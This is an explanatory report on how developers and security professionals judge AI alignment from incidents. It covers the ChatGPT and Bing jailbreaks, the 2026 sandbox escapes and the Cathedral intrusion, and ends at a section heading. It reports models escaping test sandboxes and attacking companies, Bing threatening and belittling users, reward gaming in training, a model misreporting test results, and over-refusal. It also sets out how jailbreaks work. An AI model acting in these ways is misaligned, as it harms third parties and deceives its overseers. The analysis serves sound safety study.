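# How developers and security professionals judge AI alignment from security incidents

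## What alignment, misuse prevention and a security incident are

AI alignment is the work of making a model's own aims and behavior match what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, employ researchers to do this and publish reports on how well it worked. Few outsiders can check those reports, but everyone hears about security incidents. Someone talks a chatbot into writing an attack program, a thief uses a model to help steal everything in a government database, or a model under test gets onto the internet and attacks a real company. This report uses "practitioners" for the people who build with AI systems, run them or defend against them, who are mostly software developers and security professionals. After each such incident, practitioners argue over whether alignment is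 real, and many conclude that it is "theater".

Whether an incident can support that conclusion depends on what went wrong. The headline "AI hacked a company" fits events that have almost nothing in common.

### Aims and uses

Misalignment is when a model acts against its developers' intentions without a person steering it to do so. Misuse is when a person uses a model to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, distinguishes the two by whether the adversary is the user (misuse) or the AI system (misalignment). It defines a misaligned system as one that "knowingly" causes harm the developer did not intend, though it uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias learned in training. The paper treats mistakes as a separate category because neither the model nor its user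 has bad intent. For example, a model running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance.

Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the remedies differ. To prevent misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would do harm with them. To prevent misalignment, the developer tries to supervise training well enough that the model learns the right aims. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. Shah and colleagues admit that real cases will mix the two. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own parameters.

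Safeguards are everything a developer adds to prevent misuse. They include refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests; classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers and block prohibited ones; and account monitoring, which can lead to bans.

A model can have good aims or good safeguards without having both. A model that faithfully does what its user asks is also useful to criminals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes an outcome in which alignment techniques make a system controllable enough to be worth misusing but leave it too weak to resist misuse. Corrigibility, a system's openness to outside correction, is a common goal in safety research, but outsiders who can correct a system can also repurpose it. Conversely, a model might decline every request that mentions malware and still tell its developers that a program passed its tests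 when it never ran them.

Refusal training falls on the border between alignment and misuse prevention, since developers intend their models to refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Since the first months of ChatGPT, people have disagreed about whether a jailbroken model counts as misaligned.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot for help getting into the mail server of a company with which the user has no connection.

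A classifier may block a harmful request before the model reads it. If the request gets through, the model declines it because it has been trained to refuse requests of that kind. If a jailbreak gets around that training, a classifier on the output can still block the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this arrangement for the company's generally released models, with classifiers checking inputs and outputs in real time to catch work such as malware development. Account monitoring is slower, but it covers many conversations, so it may catch a pattern that isn't visible in any single message. It ends with a person losing an account, perhaps after some of the damage is done.

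A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that a model is not supposed to leave. It matters when the model can run commands rather than only write text, especially in testing, where developers want to observe an attempted attack without anyone getting hurt.

The same request could come from a penetration tester, a professional whom the company has hired to break in and report the holes. Declining it would then be over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Once the model agrees to help, the outcome depends on its dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave when it has a task and some freedom. It might stray from the one mail server into a supplier's network because the way in was easier, or leave embarrassing details out of its report. Refusal training doesn't prevent either, because the request is legitimate.

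Anthropic gives vetted security professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, through a programme it expanded in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Organisations that test the company's unreleased models for hacking ability also work with reduced cyber safeguards, because a filter that blocked the model's answers would prevent them from measuring what it can do. Much of what makes a model seem "safe" to the public can therefore be removed without changing the model's aims. Anthropic wrote in its later assessment of incidents during such tests, "Ultimately, Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

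The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, finds that attacks designed to bypass safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. Content filters help a great deal against misuse but remain vulnerable to some attacks. Because each layer of safeguards lets some attacks through, developers combine several, which security professionals call defence in depth. There is little evidence on how well the combined layers work in real use.

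### Four kinds of incident

It helps to sort incidents by what failed.

In a misuse case, a person gets a model to help with an attack, and the safeguards fail to stop it. The standard example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. In its post on the campaign, Anthropic reported strengthening its safeguards by expanding detection and building better classifiers.

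Sometimes a model acts against its instructions without an attacker directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. OpenAI called it a "significant security incident", PBS reported. The failure was in both the models' behavior and the sandbox that should have contained them.

A test environment can also be left open by accident. The following week, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Semafor contrasted the two cases, noting that OpenAI's models had found and exploited vulnerabilities to get out, while in Anthropic's case someone had in effect left the environment open. The primary failure was in the configuration, but that doesn't explain why Claude went on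 attacking once it reached the internet, and Anthropic later decided that misalignment had also played a part.

Finally, in an office breach, intruders get into the business systems the laboratory uses to pay staff and pursue customers. Any other company could be breached in the same way.

One event can fall into two of these categories. In September 2026, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, which was an office breach for OpenAI and a misuse case for Anthropic. Public tallies tend to pool all four categories. The incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, files the Claude test attacks under "AI Incident", a label that doesn't show whether a model, a user or a technician was at fault. The machine-written justification in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the incident to a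 malfunction of the AI systems, and the malfunction to misconfigured test environments.

### The Cathedral intrusion

The office breach is the kind of incident that people most easily mistake for another kind, and there was a clear example in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup only months old, reported that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting office, founded the company. Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report security flaws.

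The agents got in through flaws in other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026), written for security teams, says they beat "the procurement stack around" the AI, not the AI itself. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's original reporting, adds that these systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said the intruders did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights, which are the trained parameters that make up the model.

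The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral's draft report presents the finding as a wake-up call about the gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic answered that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully kept to the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum. According to Anthropic, the "under 12 hours" came after Cathedral had spent days trying and failing to break Anthropic's own software, before it turned to the vendors' products. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral has a commercial interest in alarm, while Anthropic has an interest in playing the incident down. Tangermann (2026)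 noted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Cathedral sells cybersecurity, that investors value it at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, outside applications that plug into a company's systems cause trouble everywhere, and Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

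The incident concerns Anthropic's security as an ordinary office. The intruder did not get in through Claude, and nobody has reported that Claude misbehaved. The agents that broke in belonged to Cathedral and followed its instructions. The same flaws would have let them into an insurance company that had bought the same software. The break-in was equally likely whether Claude's aims are good or bad, so it isn't evidence for either.

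The incident does bear on misuse, because a thief who got from the personnel files to the weights would have a model without classifiers or account monitoring, and could train away its refusals. An unnamed Trump administration official raised a similar concern, telling the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. That is a good reason to worry about Anthropic's vendors, but it isn't evidence of what Claude would do unwatched.

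### Where practitioners argue, and what "theater" means

Much of the argument takes place on a few sites. Hacker News, a discussion board that the startup investor Y Combinator has run since 2007, draws programmers and founders, who vote links and comments up or down. r/LocalLLaMA is a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It started in 2023, soon after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked. Safeguards often get in its members' way by making models refuse harmless requests, and members know from experience how easily a model's owner can remove those safeguards. Security professionals talk on X and on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that many of them moved to after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. On LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, writers worried about the aims of AI systems well before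 people were jailbreaking chatbots, and they usually use "alignment" to refer to those aims.

A popular comment on any of these sites shows what appealed to the people who opened that thread that day, so it is weak evidence of what practitioners in general believe. The groups are also neither isolated nor uniform. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post explaining the company's 186-page report "for the cybers", discusses the ratings for misalignment and for chemical and biological misuse separately and with some care.

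The word "theater" comes from "security theater", a term the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. It means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. One of his examples is the soldiers who guarded American airports after September 2001 with no bullets in their guns. He thought theater sometimes had value. In a 2007 essay he defended the tamper-resistant packaging introduced after the Tylenol poisonings of 1982. A poisoner could easily get round it, but it brought people's fear back down to match the risk.

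Someone who calls alignment theater may be making any of three charges, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that alignment does not work, which is a claim about how often it fails. A single jailbreak disproves a developer's promise of perfection, so it is a fair reply to some marketing, but it is weak evidence of how often the safeguards fail. In most cases, it is also evidence about the safeguards rather than the model's aims.

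Another charge is that safety work is for show. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports a common version, that laboratories issuing ominous warnings about their own products can seem to be engaged in a strange form of marketing. This is a claim about motive, and work done purely to impress people can still be effective. Spending money where no customer would notice would count against the charge. Anthropic says that in February 2026 it threw away three days of a training run after the model began gaming its rewards, and that in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to repair them. These are the company's own statements, published when it was under pressure, but they describe disruptions that a company acting only for show would have avoided.

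The remaining charge is that alignment, as practised, solves the wrong problem, even if the safeguards work and the developers are sincere. Two points in Semafor's article could support this charge: most commercial AI is connected to the internet anyway, so better laboratory sandboxes do nothing for it, and attackers can strip the protections from open-weight models that are nearly as capable as the leading commercial ones. Cathedral's route through the sales software could also support it. The charge has force against a developer who offers refusals as the answer to AI-assisted crime. It does not apply to alignment in the proper sense, because whether a model pursues its own ends when unwatched is a separate problem from whether criminals have other tools.

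### Counting incidents

The claim people most often support with incidents is that safeguards do not work. To see what a count of incidents can show, suppose two developers each receive a million malicious requests. If the first developer's safeguards stop 99.9% of them and the second's stop 90%, 1,000 requests succeed against the first and 100,000 against the second, a hundredfold difference in harm.

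The public sees only the successful malicious requests that somebody detects and discloses. Suppose 1,000 requests succeed against the better developer and 100,000 against the weaker one. If one success in 1,000 becomes public for both, the public counts are 1 and 100, which accurately reflect the difference. But if the weaker developer hardly looks for misuse, and only one in 100,000 of its successes becomes public, each developer has 1 public case. The public count is the number of malicious requests multiplied by the share that succeed and the share of successes that become public, so an observer who knows only the count cannot work out the share that succeed.

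The share of incidents that becomes public varies widely. Anthropic first searched its test records for attacks on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest of these, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic then discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The public total had risen from zero to three and then to four within weeks, although the models had not changed. Companies also disclose lapses in their safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) covered the company's admission that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for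 133 million exchanges with contractors. That figure is the number of exchanges that lacked one layer of protection, and it doesn't show how many involved misuse.

In practice people rarely count. They reason from the bare fact that something happened: there has been a breach, so the safeguards are bad. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the weight of that inference. Go back to the case where one success in 1,000 becomes public at both developers. Each of the better developer's 1,000 successes stays hidden with probability 0.999, so all of them stay hidden with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, about 0.37. The chance of at least one public case is therefore about 0.63. For the weaker developer, with 100 expected cases, it is as good as 1. Someone who starts at even odds on whether a developer's safeguards are bad, and then hears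 of a case, should move to

1 × 0.5 / (1 × 0.5 + 0.63 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61.

That is slightly higher than 0.50, although one set of safeguards lets through a hundred times as much as the other. Changing the assumptions changes the answer considerably.

| Assumption | Expected public cases, good / bad safeguards | Chance of at least one, good / bad | Belief in "bad" after one hears of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
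| One success in 1,000 becomes public | 1 / 100 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.61 |
| The same, but only one in 100,000 at the weaker developer | 1 / 1 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.50 |
| One in 1,000, with ten times as many malicious requests | 10 / 1,000 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One in 100,000 at both developers | 0.01 / 1 | 0.01 / 0.63 | 0.98 |

The practitioner's instinct is right in the bottom row. If good safeguards would almost never produce a public case, then one case is strong evidence that the safeguards are poor. People bring that expectation from fields where it holds, such as bank vaults and aircraft. It fits a popular AI model badly because the number of attempts is enormous, and the more people use a model, the less anyone can infer from the existence of at least one public case. The calculation also depends on successes coming to light independently of one another. This condition fails for a universal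 jailbreak, which works across a whole class of prohibited requests, because a single discovery can lead to thousands of successes. A report of a universal jailbreak therefore deserves more weight than a report of one bad answer.

A count of incidents would be more informative than knowing only that one had happened, provided the observer also knew how many people had tried to cause one and how hard the developer had looked for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring, so outsiders mostly have to guess at both.

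## The first jailbreaks of ChatGPT and Bing, 2022 to 2023

Within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, people were drawing conclusions about alignment from single bad answers. On 4 December the programmer Simon Willison published *A new AI game* (2022), which described a game of talking the chatbot into suggesting crimes. Other users posted screenshots of their own versions on Twitter. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Users could often get round this training by phrasing a request oddly, and anyone with an account could check this in a few minutes.

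### Alexander's argument about control

That December, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, used the screenshots to argue that the leading AI companies "do not know how to control their AIs". He wrote that readers did not have to care whether a chatbot says racist things, because OpenAI cared and had still failed to prevent such answers, despite a lot of effort and the best technique it knew. People in the field, he added, had freely told him that they had no better technique for smarter systems.

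Alexander based part of his argument on an experiment by Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. If that pattern held, cutting failures to a thousandth of the original rate would take ten halvings, or 60,000 examples, and the rate would never reach zero. He thought this might be good enough for a chatbot. OpenAI would probably fix its publicity problem, and might reach the usual standard of computer security, where a spy agency and a few obsessives can break in but everyone else uses the product as intended. He thought the same approach would not be good enough for a system whose first failure is a disaster, or for one clever enough to behave well only while someone is watching.

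The screenshots are good evidence that OpenAI could not reliably make ChatGPT follow a rule, but they could not show a model hiding its intentions. Alexander himself thought ChatGPT was too simple to try to hide them.

His claim about control would gain support if a developer made one kind of output a top priority, worked on it for years and still could not get rid of it. Research on image classifiers, an older field, offers something close to that. In a talk quoted by Willison (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini told people working on language models that his community had written over 9,000 papers in ten years on making image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures, with very little progress, and that their own problem was harder. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) likewise describes developers patching each attack while many similar ones remain.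 But the comparison with image classifiers also limits what a jailbreak can prove. Image classifiers are easy to fool even though they have no aims to speak of, so being easy to fool is not a sign of bad aims.

Some people also took the jailbreaks as proof that OpenAI had been naive. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the company probably thought it was trying hard, but had nobody creative enough at breaking things. A LessWrong commenter replied that OpenAI had said at the launch that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and that the attacks were not hard to find. The commenter thought OpenAI more likely knew about them and released the model anyway, since most of the forbidden information was a web search away. But the commenter agreed that OpenAI had no working solution, which was what mattered to Alexander. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky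 co-founded, makes a case similar to Alexander's in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, quoting OpenAI's 2023 admission that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

### Bing without a trick

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on a newer OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing and began letting people in from a waiting list. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, collected early screenshots. In one conversation, a user who tried no tricks asked where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet because the year was 2022. When the user disagreed, Bing suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, called the user unreasonable and stubborn, and finally displayed a button for the user to admit being wrong and apologise.

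Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got Bing to reveal its confidential instructions and tweeted about them. When he later asked for its opinion of him, Bing searched the web, found the tweets, described him as a potential threat and wrote that its rules were "more important than not harming you". This case was less clear, because von Hagen had introduced the comparison by asking which of the two mattered more.

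The most famous conversation came later and unsettled Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, so deeply that he could not sleep afterwards, GeekWire reported. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an article in a computing journal, describes Roose as goading the chatbot into an evil persona through long, insistent prompting.

Microsoft's explanation fits Roose's conversation better than the Avatar user's, because it doesn't account for why a question about cinema times ended in a demand for an apology. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into answers outside its designed tone. It also said that the model sometimes reflects the tone of the questions, which Engadget found more interesting in *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*. Microsoft was experimenting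 with letting users restart a conversation and adjust its tone, according to Fortune (2023).

On LessWrong, the researcher Evan Hubinger collected the examples in a post titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and called them "definitely worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks". Zvi Mowshowitz included a shortened version in the first issue of his newsletter, *AI #1*, and the collection spread further from there. Hubinger and Willison both thought the screenshots were genuine because the cases were so similar, but neither could be certain about every one. The selection was also skewed. One commenter guessed that Bing's unwanted behavior was mostly inventing sources and that threats were wildly overrepresented. Another replied that threatening customers is the failure Microsoft would mind most, which is true but doesn't show that threats were common.

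What Bing shows about alignment depends on how Microsoft trained it. Hubinger raised what he called the scary hypothesis, that Bing ran on a larger model and that larger models are harder to correct. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on written instructions, including one to give "entertaining and engaging" responses. A commenter on Hubinger's post similarly argued that Bing was a GPT-4 model hurriedly trained on sample dialogues without human feedback, and later added that this had been confirmed. The commenter also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model out without more training.

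If that account is right, Bing is a strong example of misalignment but weak evidence that alignment techniques fail, because Microsoft had left out RLHF, the main technique of the day. ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, had been public since November without producing anything like Bing's range of hostile answers, as Willison noted at the time. The comparison is rough, since the two products ran on different models and Bing could search the web, but it suggests that RLHF helped a good deal when users were not trying to break the chatbot. However, the long comment's writer wrote a year and a half later that personas like Bing's kept turning up in other companies' models, perhaps because their training data included text about Bing.

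Another comment in the thread explains why the episode did not resolve the disagreement. People often say they will take a risk seriously once there is a "warning shot", but they have to judge whether an event was one, and someone who does not already believe in the danger sees a minor bug. Accounts of Bing differ in the same way. The journal article describes a reporter goading a chatbot, while a personal blog post, *Bing Sydney* (2025), describes a model that was "horrifically misaligned" and says this was no simple jailbreak.

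### Whose intentions count

While the Bing screenshots were still circulating, a LessWrong post told people to stop posting jailbreaks, which it called prompt injections, on Twitter and calling them misalignment. It argued that a jailbreak is a technique for misuse, in which a clever user tries to make the model do what he wants and the model isn't pursuing any goal of its own. It also argued that expecting a model to refuse whatever its maker dislikes, even when the user insists, sets a higher standard than anyone applies to kitchenware or people. Con artists and salesmen regularly talk people into acting against their values, and despite this its author would still call his grandmother aligned.

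The post then questioned whether OpenAI was really trying. Its guess was that management wanted the refusals mainly for publicity, to keep embarrassing text out of ordinary conversations. If a user needs many attempts to get something offensive, everybody can see that the user was seeking it, and the company is hardly embarrassed. On this view, the screenshots are very weak evidence about OpenAI's competence, because they show it failing to prevent something it wasn't trying to prevent.

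Commenters objected that a model that helps a user build a bomb may be aligned with that user but is misaligned with the company that trained it to refuse. One gave the example of a stolen phone, which nobody thinks should unlock for the thief even though the thief is now its user. Another argued that if outsiders can never know what a developer truly wanted, no misbehavior by an AI system could count as misalignment.

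If alignment is defined by what developers intend, the objectors are right that a jailbroken refusal is a failure of alignment. The most useful suggestion in the thread was to judge how serious the failure is by how much effort it takes to cause. A grandmother is dangerous if a mild insult makes her violent, but not if she becomes violent only when drugged. By that measure, the Avatar conversation is a far more serious failure than the ChatGPT jailbreaks. A commenter made the same distinction about Bing in general, saying that nobody had crafted the inputs to produce the hostility and that it served neither Microsoft's purposes nor the user's.

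The claim that companies care only about publicity can also be tested. If it were true, a company would stop improving its safeguards once users had to make a visible effort to produce failures. Companies have since gone further, for example with the classifiers Anthropic runs against determined attackers, so the claim looks weaker now than it did in 2023.

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar also consider how much effort an attack takes, but they judge the developers less harshly. They argue that RLHF made a product like ChatGPT possible by largely solving the problem of chatbots producing offensive text for unsuspecting users. It also helps against casual troublemakers, alongside other defences such as scanning for known attacks. But they say it was never a viable defence against anyone who can write code or has a small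 budget, because such a person can train the refusals out of an open model. In The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), the head of an AI security company says that removing refusals was very complicated a year earlier, but "now you can just do it from your phone".

If they are right, the public learns little from a jailbreak by a skilled attacker, because nobody should have expected the model to withstand it. They compare a plain chatbot to content moderation on social media, where single failures rarely do much damage. They make an exception for models with access to private data such as email, where one successful attack can do irreversible harm. Many of today's AI agents have such access. The essay is less convincing in a note on AI systems that go rogue. They argue that whether alignment will protect against such systems is moot, because well-resourced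 people will misuse AI sooner and alignment will not stop them. But alignment could still protect against rogue AI even if it fails to prevent misuse, and a model that acts badly with nobody misusing it needs a separate remedy.

### Jailbreaks as a form of control

Late in 2023 Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two researchers who call themselves AI optimists, drew the opposite conclusion from Alexander's. They wrote that a jailbreak is itself a method of controlling AI, so jailbreaks cannot show that AI is hard to control. Pope had argued a few months earlier that the developer trains the model to behave one way, a user writes a prompt that makes it behave another way, and the model generally follows whichever influence came last. He compared concluding that AI systems are uncontrollable to watching table tennis and deciding that the balls have an inner tendency to reverse direction.

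Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment under Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He argued that the developer wanted a model that would never say certain things whatever anyone typed, but a little pressure made it say them. Marks granted that the attacker had succeeded at alignment, but said the developer had failed. Someone replied that a human still has to carry out the jailbreak, so the example shows humans keeping control.

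Pope and Belrose use "control" differently from Marks. They mean that some human directs the model, which is comforting to anyone who fears that machines will pursue ends of their own. Marks means that the responsible human directs it, which is what a bank or a hospital needs to know before buying the product. Pope and Belrose's claim would gain support if jailbroken models did only what the attacker asked, and lose support if a jailbreak set off conduct that neither the attacker nor the responsible human wanted. The ordinary ChatGPT jailbreak fits their account, but the Avatar conversation does not.

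In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, asked whether the field should drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that people use AI systems as tools today, but once the systems are agents, someone who wants to misuse one will tell it to do something on its own. From then on, the event will look much like an AI system going wrong unprompted, with only "the very first bit" being different.

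Ngo also argued that the technical work overlaps. Monitoring users requires much the same tools as monitoring models. Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model, resembles finding a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Jailbreaking has a counterpart too, because one AI system might send another an input that makes it misbehave. For governance, he thought it mattered more who was involved and how powerful they were. Someone worried about terrorists building bioweapons might want to restrict open models, whereas someone worried about states might want more of them, since states will have the AI anyway and open models help with defence. He proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately, regardless of which of them is in charge.

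Defenders can reasonably plan for malicious users and models acting alone as if they were the same threat. This approach would be justified if a monitor built to catch criminal users also caught models acting alone. But it works badly for interpreting incidents, because an observer must know where the goal came from to learn anything about a model's aims. Some remedies also depend on the goal's source. For example, banning a malicious user was not an option when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because there was no such user.

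### The argument from failed generalisation

In 2026 another LessWrong post returned to the question and presented jailbreaking as empirical evidence for inner misalignment. A model is misaligned in this sense if it behaved well in training but learned something other than what its developers meant to teach, so that it stops behaving well when conditions change. The post was aimed at people who expect alignment to be fairly easy because the training data is full of human values and a capable model will pick them up.

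Its argument is limited to flagrant requests, such as help with attacking a hospital. "Don't help people do obvious serious harm" is about as simple as a moral rule gets. It appears throughout the training data, developers have reinforced it for years, and models can state it correctly, so alignment should be easiest here. Yet a model that refuses a flagrant request will often grant it after a change of wording or format that makes no difference to the harm. The model must therefore have learned a narrower rule, roughly "refuse requests that look like the ones in training", which matches the intended rule only when requests look familiar.

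The philosopher Raphaël Millière had reached a similar diagnosis in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025). He argues that the most persistent jailbreaks set one of a model's trained norms against another, usually helpfulness against harmlessness, and that the model follows whichever norm the prompt's wording makes more prominent. He calls the alignment shallow because training mainly changes the first few words of an answer and leaves the underlying abilities in place, so a handful of new training examples can bring the harmful behavior back.

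One reply to the 2026 post argued that a deceived model can still have sound values. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him he is playing a simulation. The commenter argued that many jailbreaks work similarly, by describing unusual circumstances in which helping really would be right, and the model believes them. On this view, the model is gullible but not immoral, and such a jailbreak could not work unless the model had absorbed some morality to appeal to.

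If deception explains why jailbreaks work, a plausible story should work better than a silly one, and it should still work when reworded. The evidence is mostly against this. The commenter who made the argument also mentioned that a carefully tuned jailbreak loses much of its effect when paraphrased. Some jailbreaks are gibberish with no story. Millière tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and found cases where the reasoning included a safety concern but the model complied anyway. Nobody in the thread knew what share of real jailbreaks depend on deception, although someone could work it out from existing collections.

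A different kind of deception may explain some of the other cases. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison describes in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by a text's style than by the markers that label its source. A model that mistakes a stranger's words for its own thoughts is making a factual error, even if nobody has told it a made-up story.

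Millière answers the objection that people get conned too by arguing that they fall for such tricks mostly when they are hurried, tired or frightened. Given time, they can weigh one obligation against another, and training makes them better at it. Models do not get tired, so their failures are harder to excuse, and the more harm a system could do, the higher the standard it should meet. He sees promise in training models to reason explicitly about safety rules, as OpenAI did with o1. On one test, o1 resisted the most effective attacks better than its predecessor did, but 28% of them still succeeded.

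Another commenter thought the question was confused because a language model can play many characters besides the helpful assistant. Some jailbreaks make the model play a different character, which leaves the assistant's own alignment unchanged. The commenter compared asking whether the whole model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed. Someone replied that the public has to live with the whole model, so alignment is easy only if it is easy both to train a good character and to keep it in place under pressure. In this view, jailbreaks are strong evidence that keeping the character in place is hard. They are weaker evidence that training it is hard, since some work without any change of character. The commenter agreed that the character is hard to keep in place, and added that long emotional conversations with a vulnerable person can also dislodge it, and that these cases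 deserve more attention than jailbreaks because the user isn't attacking the model.

A commenter in the thread also cited a theorem by Yotam Wolf and colleagues as proof that jailbreaks can never be fixed, because some prompt can make any possible behavior almost certain. After an argument, he reread the paper and withdrew the claim. The theorem shows only that, within the paper's framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behavior, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that rises as the prompts get longer. His opponent's best point, which holds under either reading, was that every lock has a key that opens it, and security means making that key too hard to find. Whether a jailbreak exists therefore matters less than how hard it is to find and how far it reaches. That distinction became a policy question in 2026, when the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's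 Fable 5, apparently over a reported jailbreak, according to the company's statement on Willison's blog.

The post makes a good case that models have not learned the simple rule their developers wanted, and that alignment is harder than the optimists expected. Its case that models have a rival objective is weaker. A jailbroken model usually does what the user is pushing it to do, as one would expect if it were strongly inclined to help and refused inconsistently. Evidence of a rival objective would be a model that pursued the same unwanted objective in many different settings without anyone pushing it to.

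### Better alignment, easier misuse

A strong habit of helping also comes from alignment work. Millière notes that before such training, a language model given a plain question may repeat it or produce variations on it. The model has no tendency to refuse, but it is of little use to a criminal until it learns to follow instructions.

*Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, develops this into a trade-off. Aligning an AI system with the goals of one group does not protect people outside that group, and the more powerful the system, the greater the risk to them. Aligning it with everybody would solve this in principle, but alignment techniques are general, and whoever gets hold of the system can use them again for other ends. The inventors of constitutional AI, in which a model's training feedback comes from another model, acknowledged that the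 method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

The danger each technique adds depends on who can use it. Anyone who can type to a model can try a jailbreak. Retraining a model requires deeper access. Editing its internal representations, for example to make it more or less honest, requires access to the model itself, which only the developer has if the model is closed. The danger also depends on whether a system keeps the goals it once learned or continues adjusting to what its operators want. A system that continues adjusting is less likely to drift out of alignment, but it is more useful to an operator with bad intentions.

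The paper is mainly about future systems far more capable than today's, and it presents the trade-off as plausible but unproven. A direct test would compare how much a raw model helps a criminal with how much the same model helps after it has learned to follow instructions and someone has removed its refusals. If the second version helps more, alignment to users has increased the harm that misuse can do.

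Alignment research on robustness, including resistance to jailbreaks, largely avoids the trade-off. It tries to keep a model's behavior steady on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which makes the model harder to redirect without making it more obedient. But a perfectly robust model would be just as hard to correct if its developers had given it the wrong goals.

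## Open-weight models judged by refusals and test scores

The arguments about ChatGPT and Bing relied on screenshots of a few conversations. People who run open-weight models on their own computers have more evidence, because they can use the same model for months without a company changing it. They notice safety training mostly when the model refuses a request, such as writing a horror scene or explaining a piece of malware. They then reword the request or look for another model. Companies and governments test the same models by sending them harmful requests and publishing the percentage that they answer, so a refusal that annoys a user improves the model's score.

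### The r/LocalLLaMA study

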